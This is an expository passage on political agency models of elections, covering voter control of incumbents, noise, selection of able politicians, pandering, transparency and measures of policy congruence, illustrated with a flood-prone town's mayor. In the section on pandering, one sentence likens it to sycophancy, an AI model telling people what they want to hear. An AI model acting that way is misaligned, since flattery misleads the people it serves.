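So far the residents have acted as one voter. Ferejohn also considers what happens if the mayor can divide the benefits among them and each votes according to their own share.

Suppose five neighbourhoods of equal size each demand €10,000 of street repairs in return for their votes. The mayor needs only three of them, so two get nothing. Either of those two would have done better by asking for €9,000, since the mayor would then have served it instead of a more expensive one. Whichever neighbourhoods are left out always have this reason to ask for less, so the bidding stops only when all five demand nothing and the mayor wins re-election without doing any work.

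Challengers cannot help the residents by making promises. A challenger could offer three neighbourhoods €5,000 each, but once elected would have no more incentive to deliver the money than the present mayor has, so residents have no reason to believe the offer.

Voters regain control if they all vote on the same measure of overall performance. A mayor whom all residents judge by total repairs cannot win by satisfying only a majority that takes little effort to please, and has to work as hard as if there were a single voter. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting. Ferejohn suggests that it may help explain evidence that many people vote on the state of the national economy more than on their own finances. On this account, such voters need not be altruistic, because each of them is worse off if everyone votes selfishly.

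Getting residents to vote on the same measure is hard, because they may disagree about which one to use and politicians will try to tempt some of them away with private favours. Voting on total repairs also lets the mayor choose who benefits, so all the repairs could go to the streets where the mayor's friends live.

Control collapses completely only in the extreme case where the mayor can direct benefits precisely and neighbourhoods can keep lowering their demands. The mayor cannot direct the benefits of an embankment that protects the whole town, because nobody behind it can be left out. Ferejohn's argument applies best to jobs, contracts and local repairs, which politicians can give to some voters and not others.

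### How noise weakens the incentive

In Ferejohn's model, the mayor knows the circumstances before deciding how hard to work, but a real mayor has to maintain the pumps before anyone knows how much it will rain. The following illustration, which is not from his paper, shows how this kind of noise affects effort.

Suppose that effort *a* costs the mayor *a*²/2 and that re-election is worth *W*. Voters see a result equal to *a* plus noise, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. They expect an effort of *a*\* and keep the mayor if the result is at least *a*\*. The chance of re-election is then

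*F*((*a* − *a*\*)/*σ*),

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. A little more effort raises this chance by *f*((*a* − *a*\*)/*σ*)/*σ* per unit, where *f* is the standard normal density, the familiar bell curve. It also costs *a* per unit. The mayor therefore increases effort until

*W* × *f*((*a* − *a*\*)/*σ*)/*σ* = *a*.

In equilibrium voters' expectations are correct, so *a* equals *a*\* and the density is *f*(0), or about 0.4. This gives

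*a* ≈ 0.4 × *W*/*σ*.

If *W* is 10 and *σ* is 2, the mayor's effort is about 2. If *σ* doubles to 4, effort falls to about 1. To restore it, voters would have to make the office twice as valuable.

Extra effort helps the mayor only when it turns a narrow defeat into a narrow victory. More noise spreads the possible results over a wider range, so fewer fall close to the voters' standard and the incentive to work is weaker. A stricter or more lenient standard would also weaken the incentive, because the most likely results would be further from it. The mayor wins half the time at either level of noise, so nobody could tell from the re-election rate that the mayor works half as hard when there is more noise.

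The formula no longer holds if noise is very small compared with the value of office, roughly when *σ* is below 0.4 times the square root of *W*. The mayor would then rather do almost nothing and lose than make the effort the formula predicts, as in Ferejohn's model when the standard is too high.

The illustration also gives a reason for longer terms. If noise is independent from year to year and voters judge the average result over the term, a four-year average contains half as much noise as a single year's result. If the value of office and the cost of effort also grow in proportion to the length of the term, and the mayor does not discount the future, effort per year is twice as high with a four-year term as with a one-year term. Barro's argument favors shorter terms, so the best length depends on whether delay or noise is the bigger problem.

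*Political Agency*, a set of lecture slides by Acemoglu (2017), includes a model with a similar result. Voters in the model cannot separate the effect of a politician's ability from the effect of the share of public money the politician leaves for public services. When abilities vary twice as widely, politicians leave half as much.

### Would voters carry out the threat?

In Barro's and Ferejohn's models, voters gain nothing by carrying out their threat to dismiss an incumbent who performed poorly. The term is over by election day, so dismissal cannot undo the poor performance, and any replacement will behave exactly as the incumbent would if reelected.

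Ferejohn insists that voters cannot bind themselves in advance and that politicians will ignore a threat voters would not want to carry out. His own voting rule barely passes this test. As Gieczewski and Li explain, voters lose nothing by dismissing the mayor as they threatened, but they would also lose nothing by keeping the mayor. Any sequence of standards passes the same test, including one under which voters re-elect everybody.

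A tie like this is easily broken. Acemoglu considers what happens if replacing a politician has even a small downside, such as a new mayor needing a few weeks to learn how the sluice gates work. Voters who consider only future benefits would then keep the present mayor however bad past results were, and a mayor who foresees this has no reason to work.

Voters might still punish poor performance to protect their reputation for doing so. If they re-elect one mayor who performed poorly, later mayors may conclude that voters won't punish them either. *The Political Economy of Dynamic Elections* (Duggan and Martinelli, 2017) surveys models of repeated elections and concludes that repetition eases the commitment problems of both voters and politicians. For reputation to have this effect in a town, later mayors have to infer from an earlier vote that voters punish poor performance. Thousands of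 residents also have to care what those mayors infer, although none of them is likely to decide the election alone.

Fearon argues that if politicians differ in ability or honesty, voters have a reason to replace an incumbent after a bad result, because they can expect better from someone else.

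## Models in which voters pick better politicians

If politicians differ in type, even slightly, voters who look ahead will choose whichever candidate they expect to do better next term. Fearon gives this as the reason for replacing a poor performer, but it also limits what voters can threaten, because they will keep a mayor who let the pumps rust if she still looks better than the challenger.

### How much one noisy result reveals

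Suppose that good mayors produce results of 1 on average and bad mayors 0, whatever voters do, and that half of all possible mayors are good. Noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If voters see a result *y*, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

odds that the mayor is good = earlier odds × *e*^(*y* − 0.5).

Voters initially think a new mayor is as likely to be good as bad, and they think the same of an untried challenger. A result of 0.5 leaves their estimate of the mayor unchanged and a higher result raises it, so they do best to keep any mayor who scores above 0.5.

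About 69 percent of good mayors and 31 percent of bad ones pass this test. Half of all mayors lose, and half of their replacements are good, so the share of good mayors after the election is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 60 percent. The best standard is still 0.5 if the amount of noise changes, but the election then sorts mayors better or worse:

| Standard deviation of noise | Good mayors who win re-election | Bad mayors who win re-election | Share of good mayors after the election |
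|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 67% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 55% |

If voters could see types directly, 75 percent of mayors would be good after one election, since half of the replacements would still be bad. Noise as large as the difference between the types therefore eliminates more than half of the possible gain. If voters applied the same standard every term, the share of good mayors would rise to 64 percent after a second election and 69 percent in the long run. Voters could do better still by considering each mayor's whole record.

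In the same example, trying to select good politicians can weaken the threat of punishment. Suppose voters think a mayor is 80 percent likely to be good and the challenger 50 percent likely. A result of 0, which is typical of a bad mayor, lowers their estimate of her only to 71 percent, and they should keep her after any result above about −0.9. If she is a bad type who could secretly work hard enough to produce 1 on average, the extra work would raise her chance of re-election by only 16 percentage points. With a standard of 0.5, it would raise her chance by 38 points. Voters would like her to expect the stricter standard, but they would not want to apply it on election day.

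### When bad politicians imitate good ones

Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019) argue in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* that voters can use elections both to select politicians and to punish poor performance, and that the two aims are fully consistent if the types of politician differ in whether they need an incentive to work. A good mayor maintains the pumps regardless, whereas a bad one does so only to be reelected. By keeping whoever looks good, voters also reward work, because a bad mayor has to work to look good. The paper is a reply to some readers of Fearon, who have taken him to mean that voters cannot use elections for both purposes.

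Banks and Sundaram, in *Optimal Retention in Agency Problems*, analyse a principal who hires one agent after another and cannot commit to a retention rule. They prove that, under general conditions, there are equilibria in which the principal keeps an agent only after a result above some critical level, and better types take better actions. Banks and Sundaram (1998), in *Optimal Retention in Principal/Agent Models*, add that agents do less after being retained but still outperform untried agents on average, because the principal has replaced many of the worst. Each type also works harder than it would if all agents were of that type. One reason is that voters would never re-elect a politician who will be idle in the last term if all politicians were identical, but when politicians differ, a good record can make one worth keeping even for that term. Uncertainty about types nevertheless cannot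 benefit the principal, except in cases that they consider uninteresting.

Selection is harder when bad politicians imitate good ones. Suppose that a bad mayor can imitate a good one by producing 1 on average, at some personal sacrifice. With a standard of 0.5, this raises the chance of re-election from 31 to 69 percent, so it is worthwhile if the sacrifice is less than 38 percent of the value of another term. If half of the bad mayors do this, average results in the first term rise from 0.5 to 0.75. But half of the bad mayors now win re-election, and the share of good mayors after the election is 55 percent instead of 60. If no further election follows, bad mayors stop trying, and average results in the second term are about 0.55 instead of 0.60. The town therefore gains 0.25 from discipline in the first term and loses about 0.05 from weaker selection in the second.

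Aruoba and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to data on American governors with a two-term limit, using job approval ratings to measure performance. They estimate that 52 percent of governors are good types and that the prospect of re-election leads 27 percent of the others to work hard in their first term. Allowing a second term raises voters' welfare by 4.2 percent compared with a one-term limit. About two thirds of this gain comes from discipline and the rest from selection. Bad governors who imitate good ones reduce the selection effect by about 30 percent. They also estimate that only 42 percent of bad governors would work hard even if voters could see effort perfectly, because factors unrelated to performance influence elections and tend to favour incumbents. These figures are less certain because approval ratings may reflect events that governors do not control. *Electoral Accountability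 and Control in US Cities*, a study of mayors in large cities with two-term limits, also finds that effort accounts for more of the total effect than selection does.

In the model in *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy* (Duggan and Martinelli 2019), voters demand better results as politicians value office more, and politicians above the average type provide them. If office is valuable enough and some further conditions hold, even the worst type imitates them, and nearly everybody wins re-election. Elections then do very little to select better politicians, but they strongly discipline those in office. A re-election rate close to 100 percent is therefore poor evidence that voters have lost control.

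Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, also find that selection disappears when politicians with a two-term limit care a great deal about office. Unlike an incumbent entering a second term, a challenger entering a first can run again. If the wish for re-election mainly makes politicians work harder, voters have a reason to prefer the challenger. Kartik and Van Weelden suggest that this may help explain why several studies have found incumbents at a disadvantage in India, Brazil, Zambia and Eastern Europe, though they mention other work that finds none in Brazil or India.

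### Working to look able

Bad mayors in these models know that they are bad. The economist Bengt Holmström instead modeled the careers of managers who do not know their own ability, and political economists later adapted his model to elections. Its central idea, now called career concerns, is that people work hard to influence what others will believe about their ability.

Suppose that

result = ability + effort + noise,

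where ability averages zero among politicians and neither the mayor nor the voters know hers. Voters do not see her effort either, but they can work out how much effort a mayor in her position would make. They subtract this amount, *a*\*, from the result and treat what remains as evidence of ability. If it is above zero, she is probably better than the average challenger, and they keep her.

Voters see through her efforts in the sense that they allow for them correctly and do not overrate her on average. She still cannot relax, because they would subtract *a*\* anyway and mistake her missing effort for low ability. If ability has standard deviation *τ* and noise has standard deviation *σ*, and if effort costs *a*²/2 and re-election is worth *W* as in the earlier illustration of noise, she chooses

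*a* ≈ 0.4 × *W*/√(*τ*² + *σ*²).

With *W* at 10, *σ* at 2 and *τ* at 1, the mayor's effort is about 1.8, compared with about 2 when all mayors have the same ability. Differences in ability act as extra noise for the mayor, because they too can decide the election regardless of what she does.

This incentive is slightly weaker, but voters now want to carry out their threat to replace the mayor. A poor enough result makes the challenger look sufficiently better to outweigh the small inconvenience of switching. When all mayors were identical, that inconvenience was enough to make voters keep the incumbent.

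### When harder work hides ability

In this formula, effort adds the same amount to the result whatever the mayor's ability, so voters learn as much about a hard-working mayor as about an idle one. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, show that this is a special case. Let *g*(*a*, type) be the average result of a politician who makes effort *a*. What matters is the gap

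*g*(*a*, good) − *g*(*a*, bad).

If the gap grows with effort, effort and ability are complements. If it shrinks, they are substitutes.

Ashworth and colleagues consider politicians who differ in how well they get on with the bureaucracy. If the job is to design an ambitious reform, effort and ability are complements, because a good design achieves more when officials work hard to carry it out. If the job is to check that officials do their work, effort and ability are substitutes. A mayor gains a lot from inspecting the pumps every week if her engineers ignore her, but little if they respect her. The same politician may have to do both kinds of job. Effort and ability can also be complements when effort is low and substitutes when it is high.

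When effort and ability are complements, a stronger incentive improves the mayor's work and also helps voters recognise good mayors, so discipline and selection do not conflict. When they are substitutes, harder work makes the results of good and bad mayors more similar. Suppose stronger incentives raise the average result of good mayors from 1 to 1.1 and that of bad mayors from 0 to 0.6. The gap falls from 1 to 0.5, which harms selection as much as doubling the noise would, and the share of good mayors after the election is 55 percent instead of 60.

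Voters can end up worse off overall, but in this example only if the difference between the types is extreme. The extra effort improves average results by 0.35 in the first term. The weaker selection would outweigh this only if a good mayor were worth nearly eight units more than a bad one in the next term. The difference may well be larger in that term than in the first, because in the model a politician who faces no further election makes the least possible effort, and when effort and ability are substitutes, ability matters most when effort is low.

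Ashworth and colleagues warn researchers against judging how well elections control politicians by how strict voters are, because voters can become more lenient while politicians work harder. The mayor whom voters thought 80 percent likely to be good could survive any result above about −0.9. With the stronger incentives, voters should expect more of her but keep her after any result above about −1.9. A bad result is now weaker evidence about her type, so it takes a worse one to overturn their good opinion.

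Two towns with identical institutions can also differ in how hard their mayors work, because more than one expected level of effort can be self-fulfilling. Voters' expectations of a mayor affect how they interpret results, which affects how much she gains from effort.

### Whether voters end up with a good politician

Most models of selection allow only two terms. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) instead studies elections that continue forever, with politicians who can stay for as long as voters keep them. Good politicians always work. Opportunists value office but dislike effort, so they work only when it raises their chance of staying by enough to be worthwhile. After each term, voters see a noisy public report of the incumbent's performance, then either keep the incumbent or draw a newcomer from an endless supply.

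Elections can make opportunists work in every term only if the incentives are strong enough. Suppose that a term in office is worth 1 and effort costs *κ*, that the report is either good or bad and matches the incumbent's effort with probability *p*, and that politicians value a payoff next term at *δ* times the same payoff now. The condition is then

*δ* ≥ *κ*/(*p* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *κ*)).

If effort costs 0.3, *δ* must be at least 0.45 when reports are right 80 percent of the time and 0.94 when they are right 60 percent. A mayor with a four-year term who discounts the future by 5 percent a year has a *δ* of about 0.82, which is enough in the first case but not the second.

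Kartik and colleagues prove that if there is an equilibrium in which everyone always works, there is also one in which shirking keeps returning. If no equilibrium has everyone always working, opportunists shirk some of the time, but in every equilibrium, from some point on, whoever holds office always works.

When incentives are weak, opportunists eventually reveal their type by shirking. An opportunist could keep voters uncertain forever only by behaving more and more like a good politician. He would do this only under a continuing threat of removal, and because reports are noisy, that threat would eventually lead to his removal. If he stops working instead, voters gradually learn his type and replace him. A good politician has some chance of a run of good reports that leaves voters nearly certain of her type. They then prefer her to any newcomer, who might shirk, and there is some chance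 that her reputation never again falls low enough to change their minds. Every good newcomer has this chance, and there are always more newcomers, so one eventually stays in office permanently.

Strong incentives remove this guarantee because newcomers may be working hard too, which makes voters more willing to dismiss someone with a good record. In one equilibrium, a mayor who has received a good report loses office after the next bad one. Given her record, she is still more likely than a newcomer to be good. But voters expect that if she is an opportunist she will now shirk, while an opportunist who has just taken office might work. Even good mayors eventually receive a bad report and lose office, so the town keeps returning to newcomers who sometimes shirk. Whether a town falls into this pattern depends on what voters and politicians expect of one another.

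The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Voters must consider only the coming term, which Kartik and colleagues defend as a description of many people who cannot coordinate a long-term plan. They do not know whether the guarantee holds with a single patient voter. Voters must also lose little by replacing an incumbent, no report can prove that a politician shirked, and dismissed politicians can never return. Some politicians must be good, because if all were opportunists, there would always be an equilibrium in which they all shirk. The guarantee still holds if the model also includes politicians who never work.

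When incentives are weak, effort also never becomes permanent if politicians retire or die, although good politicians hold office almost all the time if such departures are rare enough. They may not be rare enough in practice, because voters learn slowly. With the numbers used earlier for noisy selection, voters would need six terms, or 24 years, to be 95 percent sure that a good mayor who scored exactly 1 every term was good, even if no bad mayor ever imitated a good one.

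## Models in which politicians choose what looks good

In most of the models so far, voters judge a mayor by results, so she can impress them only by producing better ones. But an election often comes after a decision and before anyone knows how it turned out. Voters can then judge only the decision, so a politician who wants another term may pick the policy voters already favour over the one she has reason to think is better. Political scientists call this pandering. AI researchers call a similar fault sycophancy, where an AI model tells people what they want to hear.

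Snyder (2011) gives an example from California. In 1950 Governor Earl Warren faced a difficult re-election campaign against an opponent who made Communist infiltration an issue. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists, although he had denounced a similar oath for university staff seven months earlier. Polls showed that a frightened public wanted such laws. According to the political economist Kenneth Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably achieve little.

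### When the better policy looks like a mistake

In 2001 Shotts, Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron published a model of when elections reward this kind of choice. In the model, incumbents differ in how well they can tell which policy is best, and voters want to re-elect the more able ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how politicians can be tempted to choose what looks good. A town must choose between a higher embankment, which residents favour, and a flood basin upstream. Given what residents know, there is a 60 percent chance that the embankment is the right choice. Half of all mayors are able and know which policy is right. The other half are weak and have only a signal, such as an engineer's report, that is right 70 percent of the time.

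If all mayors follow their information, able ones build the basin 40 percent of the time. Weak ones build it 46 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3), because their mistakes push them towards an even split. Bayes' rule then gives

chance that a mayor who builds the basin is able = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.46) ≈ 0.47,

chance that a mayor who builds the embankment is able = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.54) ≈ 0.53.

Voters who think an untried challenger has a 50 percent chance of being able should therefore vote out a mayor who builds the basin and re-elect one who builds the embankment. But when a weak mayor's report favours the basin, the basin is right 61 percent of the time, so the town would want her to build it. She gets re-elected if she ignores the report and builds the embankment, even though the voters who give her this incentive are reasoning correctly.

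The temptation fades if voters are likely to learn before the election whether the decision was right. A wrong decision proves that the mayor is weak. After a right one, the probability that she is able rises to 0.59, whichever policy she chose. Let *q* be the probability that voters find out. A weak mayor whose report favours the basin wins with probability 0.61*q* if she builds it. If she builds the embankment, she wins with probability (1 − *q*) + 0.39*q*, because she also wins whenever voters don't find out. She does better by following the report only if *q* is above about 0.82.

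When *q* is lower, some but not all weak mayors pander. If they all did, only able mayors would build basins, so building one would prove ability. In equilibrium, weak mayors ignore about 13 percent of the reports that favour the basin, which makes the two choices equally good evidence of ability. Weak mayors then choose correctly about 69 percent of the time instead of 70, so pandering does this town very little harm. It does more harm if able politicians pander too.

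### Close races and gambles

The mayor's temptation also depends on the challenger. If voters expect mayors to follow their information, a weak mayor whose report favours the basin faces these incentives:

| Chance that the challenger is able | When the mayor wins | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 47% | Unless voters learn that she was wrong | Follow the report |
| 47% to 53% | With the embankment, unless voters learn that it was wrong; with the basin, only if they learn that it was right | Build the embankment, unless *q* is high |
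| 53% to 59% | Only if voters learn that she was right | Follow the report |
| Above 59% | Never | Neither choice helps |

In the model, politicians pander only when the race is close. Canes-Wrone and Shotts looked for this pattern in 235 budget proposals that American presidents made between 1972 and 1999. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* quotes their finding that presidents whose approval was well above or well below average were the most inclined to take unpopular positions. This fits the model, although presidents with average approval may differ from the others in ways besides their electoral prospects.

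An incumbent who is behind can even gain by defying public opinion when she thinks the public is right. Suppose the challenger is 55 percent likely to be able, so the mayor wins only if voters learn that she chose correctly. Voters have a 90 percent chance of learning how the basin performed, but only a 20 percent chance for the embankment, which may not face a serious test for years. This time a weak mayor's report favours the embankment, which is 78 percent likely to be right. Building it gives her a 16 percent chance of winning (0.78 × 0.2), while building the basin gives her 20 percent (0.22 × 0.9). She therefore has a reason to choose a policy that is both unpopular and probably wrong. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts find that elections sometimes create such incentives. Under other conditions, an unpopular policy that serves the public also improves the incumbent's chances.

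Scott Ashworth and Shotts modelled in 2010 how journalists affect pandering by telling voters which choices were good. Snyder reports that informative commentary usually reduces pandering but can also increase it. Even unbiased journalists make mistakes, so a politician who believes in an unpopular policy may drop it for fear of mistaken criticism. A "yes-man" press, which criticises an incumbent only on overwhelming evidence, sometimes does better because it leaves her free to use her own judgement.

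Morelli and Van Weelden's *Ideology and Information in Policymaking* finds that politicians are more likely to pander on divisive issues than on issues where only a small minority disagrees, because voters learn more about a politician's type from a choice on a divisive issue. As a result, policy can move closer to what the majority initially wanted when the minority is larger.

### Which decisions to give to politicians, judges or voters

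If the threat of removal can make decisions worse, it may be better to leave them to someone voters cannot remove, or to the voters themselves. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* compares these arrangements. Its "judge" is any official who does not face re-election, including an appointed bureaucrat.

All officials in the model know which of two policies is best for voters. Congruent officials want that policy, and noncongruent ones want the other. The official makes one decision, faces an election if she is a politician, and makes a second decision if she is still in office. She values office for its own sake, but she also wants a legacy, which she gets from making the decision she prefers. Let *G* be the value to her of getting her way once, *R* the value of a term's pay and prestige, and *b* the value today of one unit received next term. She cares more about staying in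 office than about getting her way now if

*b* × (*G* + *R*) > *G*.

Suppose voters learn nothing about results before the election. Politicians who meet this condition then all choose the popular policy, whether or not they are congruent. Those who do not meet it follow their own preferences, and voters replace anyone who chose the unpopular policy, since noncongruent officials are more likely to choose it. The table gives the average number of right decisions out of two when 70 percent of officials are congruent.

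| Who decides | Popular policy right 60% of the time | Popular policy right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Voters directly | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| A judge | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| A politician who cares more about office | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| A politician who cares more about her legacy | 1.44 | 1.53 |

In this model, a politician who cares more about office than about her legacy is never the best choice. Her first decision follows the voters' own guess. Because that decision reveals nothing about her, her second is no better than a judge's. A politician who cares more about her legacy does better than a judge because voters can remove her if her choice looks suspicious. But she does worse than a direct vote if voters already have a good idea of what is right.

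Faster feedback strengthens the case for elections. Suppose politicians value staying in office one and a half times as much as getting their way now. If voters have more than a two-thirds chance of learning before the election whether the first decision was right, there is an equilibrium in which even noncongruent politicians make the right one. The town then gets 1.7 right decisions on average, more than under any arrangement in the table, although the election doesn't improve the choice of politician for the second decision. If the chance is lower, there is an equilibrium in which only noncongruent politicians pander, and they do so only when the popular policy is right, so voters benefit. All politicians may pander in equilibrium only if the chance is below one in six.

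Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges or appointed officials should make technical decisions, which voters know little about and where feedback is slow. Elected politicians also have less reason than these officials to study a technical question, since acting on the answer may lose them the election, and they have more reason to pay for opinion polls. Elected officials are better suited than judges to make the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war. Because a larger legacy is at stake, politicians are less tempted to pander, and voters learn more about them from their choices.

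Who should decide also depends on the risk to minorities. Suppose the town could divert floodwater onto a few farms, which might harm the farmers slightly or ruin them. A direct vote always favours diversion, even when the farmers' losses outweigh everyone else's gains. Politicians who side with the farmers lose office, but judges who do so stay. Judges are therefore best when serious harm to the minority is likely, direct votes when it is unlikely, and elected officials in between. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the US Constitution assigns decisions roughly this way. Cases involving constitutional guarantees probably put a minority at risk, and they go to federal judges with lifetime tenure.

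Besley and Abigail Payne found evidence that re-election affects even judges: people file more employment-discrimination charges in states where judges face re-election. They attribute the difference to judges' incentives rather than to the kind of person who becomes a judge. The model's comparison favors judges in one respect, however, because it draws them at random from the same pool as politicians. A government that appoints judges for their loyalty could easily end up with worse ones.

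Towns can also try to speed up feedback by having independent auditors publish detailed assessments of officials' work, which makes voters more likely to learn about a bad decision in time. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that these auditors should not be elected, because elected auditors would have the same reason to please the public as the officials they review.

### Seeing the choice or seeing the result

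Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, argues that voters benefit from seeing the results of their representatives' choices but can lose by seeing the choices themselves. In his model, as in Holmström's model of career concerns, the representative does not know her own ability.

His numerical example translates easily to a mayor who must put the town's repair fund into either shares or bonds, each equally likely to do better. Half of all mayors are able. An able mayor always recognises a year in which shares will do better, but in a year for bonds her information is no better than a coin toss. A weak mayor's information is a coin toss in every year. If mayors follow their information and residents see both the choice and the result, residents should put the chance that the mayor is able at:

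| Mayor's choice | Shares did better | Bonds did better |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 67% | 50% |
| Bonds | 0% | 50% |

Buying shares never makes the mayor look worse than buying bonds, and may make her look much better. She therefore has a reason to buy shares even when her information points to bonds, which would then be the right choice two times in three. If all mayors do this, they choose correctly only half the time, and residents learn nothing about the mayors' ability.

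If residents instead see only whether the investment paid off, success raises their estimate of the probability that the mayor is able to 60 percent, and failure lowers it to 33 percent. The mayor therefore does best by following her information, and mayors choose correctly 62.5 percent of the time. Residents also learn something about which mayors are able, so keeping the choice secret improves both discipline and selection.

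The example depends on how lopsided the able mayor's skill is. If she also recognised at least 75 percent of the years for bonds, mayors could follow their information even with residents watching. Residents should then watch, because they would learn more about ability without changing anyone's behaviour. Residents gain from promising beforehand not to look at the choice in the same cases in which they would learn most by looking, so once the mayor has invested, they will want to break the promise.

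Prat also finds that voters can safely see more of a politician's choices when they are more likely to see the results, because the fear of visible failure discourages conformity. Politicians are most likely to conform when their choices are public at once but the effects take years to appear, as with a health reform. He notes that all of the thirty or more countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while a decision is in progress. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, does not release internal recommendations until the government has carried out the decision.

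This argument for secrecy is limited because nobody in Prat's model takes bribes or neglects their work. A town that hides the mayor's investments from residents also hides any commission she may be getting from the bank.

### Work that voters can measure

Better information about one part of a job can also harm the rest of it. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this multitask problem in 1991. Suppose a mayor willingly works 40 hours a week and does not mind how she divides them between repairing streets, which residents notice, and maintaining pumps, which they do not. Without an election, she spends 20 hours on each task because that is best for the town. If street repairs win votes and pump maintenance does not, she spends all 40 hours on the streets and may add ten more.

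If the benefit from each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, the total benefit falls from 8.9 to 7.1 even though the mayor works a quarter more hours. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when other work matters and is hard to measure, a principal may do best to offer only weak rewards for measurable work. Another remedy is to divide the job, so that the mayor answers to voters for the streets while an appointed engineer looks after the pumps.

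Like work that nobody sees, work that brings results only after the election does little to help an incumbent win it. Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, model incumbents who invest too little in costly policies with future returns, because good results now make them look able. In the model, greater uncertainty reduces this short-sightedness and may leave society better off. Noise can therefore weaken the incentive to neglect the future as well as the incentive to work. Flood prevention is an obvious candidate for such neglect, and researchers have used election returns to test how voters react to disaster spending.

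### When politicians share the decision

The mayor in these examples decides alone. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* instead models a legislature whose members each answer to their own constituents and discuss their private evidence before choosing a policy. Members may misrepresent that evidence to persuade colleagues to adopt a popular policy, but they are less tempted to do so when more politicians share the decision.

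Bureaucrats can reduce pandering too. *The Unelected Hand?* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) models a politician and a bureaucrat who both know which of two policies is right. Each may be good or bad. Good officials want what voters want, while bad ones profit from one of the policies whether or not it is right. If the two officials disagree, the bureaucrat gets her way with a fixed probability, which measures her influence. Voters see only the resulting policy.

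Suppose the policy is a building permit that would enrich a developer. An honest mayor may refuse it even when the town needs the houses, because approval would make her look corrupt and she hopes to win re-election and make better decisions next term. This is pandering in a slightly wider sense, since she is avoiding the appearance of corruption rather than following voters' view of the permit. A bureaucrat with enough influence can remove the temptation, because the bureaucrat may issue the permit anyway and because that influence also affects how much the mayor can expect to achieve in another term.

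Good bureaucrats correct the mayor if wrongly refusing a permit does more harm than wrongly granting one. Otherwise they may go along with the refusal so that a good mayor is more likely to stay in office.

Bureaucrats who correct a mayor's bad decisions improve policy, but they can also mislead voters about the mayor. If a corrupt mayor tries to grant a harmful permit and an honest bureaucrat blocks it, voters see a refusal and re-elect the mayor. If an honest mayor panders by refusing a useful permit and the bureaucrat grants it, voters see an approval and may dismiss her.

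For this reason, and because some bureaucrats are themselves corrupt, Lodato and colleagues find that an intermediate level of bureaucratic influence can be best for voters. They contrast this with work by Lucy Martin and Pia Raffler, who argue, with supporting evidence, that more powerful bureaucrats weaken accountability. Bureaucrats in Martin and Raffler's model always choose the policy they prefer, but in Lodato and colleagues' model they can decide whether to go along with the politician, so their influence can end pandering.

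## Measurements of how often policy matches majority opinion

Researchers can count how often politicians do what voters want. A policy is congruent if the majority prefers it, and a legislator's vote is congruent if it matches majority opinion in the legislator's district. Congruence is easiest to measure on yes-or-no questions. A poll can show whether most people favour the death penalty, but a poll that asks only whether taxes are too high can't show which tax rate they want.

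In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka (2010) used a long-running national survey to compare majority opinion with actual policy in all 50 American states on ten yes-or-no issues, including the death penalty, same-sex marriage, school prayer and term limits for legislators. The two matched in 59 percent of the 500 cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. The figure hardly changed when he counted only people who voted (58 percent) or only people with strong opinions (60 percent). Policy matched opinion 45 percent of the time when the majority was 60 percent or smaller, and 78 percent of the time when it was above 90 percent.

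These were controversial issues, and Matsusaka expects congruence to be higher on matters that pollsters rarely ask about, such as whether to fund a fire service. There are also sensible comparisons other than the coin toss. The majority took the conservative side in 86 percent of the cases, so if every state had always chosen the conservative policy regardless of public opinion, about 86 percent of policies would have been congruent. A high score therefore doesn't show that politicians listen to voters, let alone that elections make them listen. Politicians may share their voters' opinions or have persuaded them to adopt new ones, and people also change their minds in response to policy.

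### Estimating opinion in each state

A national poll of 1,500 people will usually include only two or three from Wyoming, so Matsusaka combined surveys from several years. For about a third of his cases, he estimated opinion from the state's general ideology. Fairly large errors in estimated opinion can leave his measure unchanged, because it depends only on which side has the majority. On seven of the ten issues, the national majority was larger than two thirds.

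Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) used multilevel regression and poststratification to estimate opinion in each state. Researchers use national polls to estimate how support varies by state and by traits such as age and education. They then weight the estimated support among each type of person by that type's share of the state's population. Suppose 70 percent of adults under 40 support a policy and 40 percent of older adults do. If 40 percent of a state's adults are under 40, estimated support is 52 percent. If only 30 percent are, it is 49 percent, and a majority opposes the policy.

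Lax and Phillips estimated opinion on 39 state policies and found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. But policy was highly responsive to opinion, meaning that states with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it.

### How policy can be responsive and still be wrong

Suppose eight towns each decide whether to ban building on the flood plain. Support for a ban is 52, 55, 58 and 61 percent in the first four towns and 64, 67, 70 and 73 percent in the others. Only the last four adopt it, perhaps because landowners can block anything with less support. Policy is highly responsive to opinion, since each extra point of support raises the chance of a ban by about six percentage points. Yet a majority in every town wants a ban, so policy goes against majority opinion in half of them. If all eight towns had adopted the ban, policy would have matched majority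 opinion everywhere, but responsiveness would have been zero.

A government can respond to a change in opinion and still end up with a policy that citizens don't want. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, imagines a government with a minimum wage of $11 when citizens want $10. If citizens come to want $11 and the government responds by adding a dollar, the minimum wage rises to $12, when leaving it at $11 would have matched what they want.

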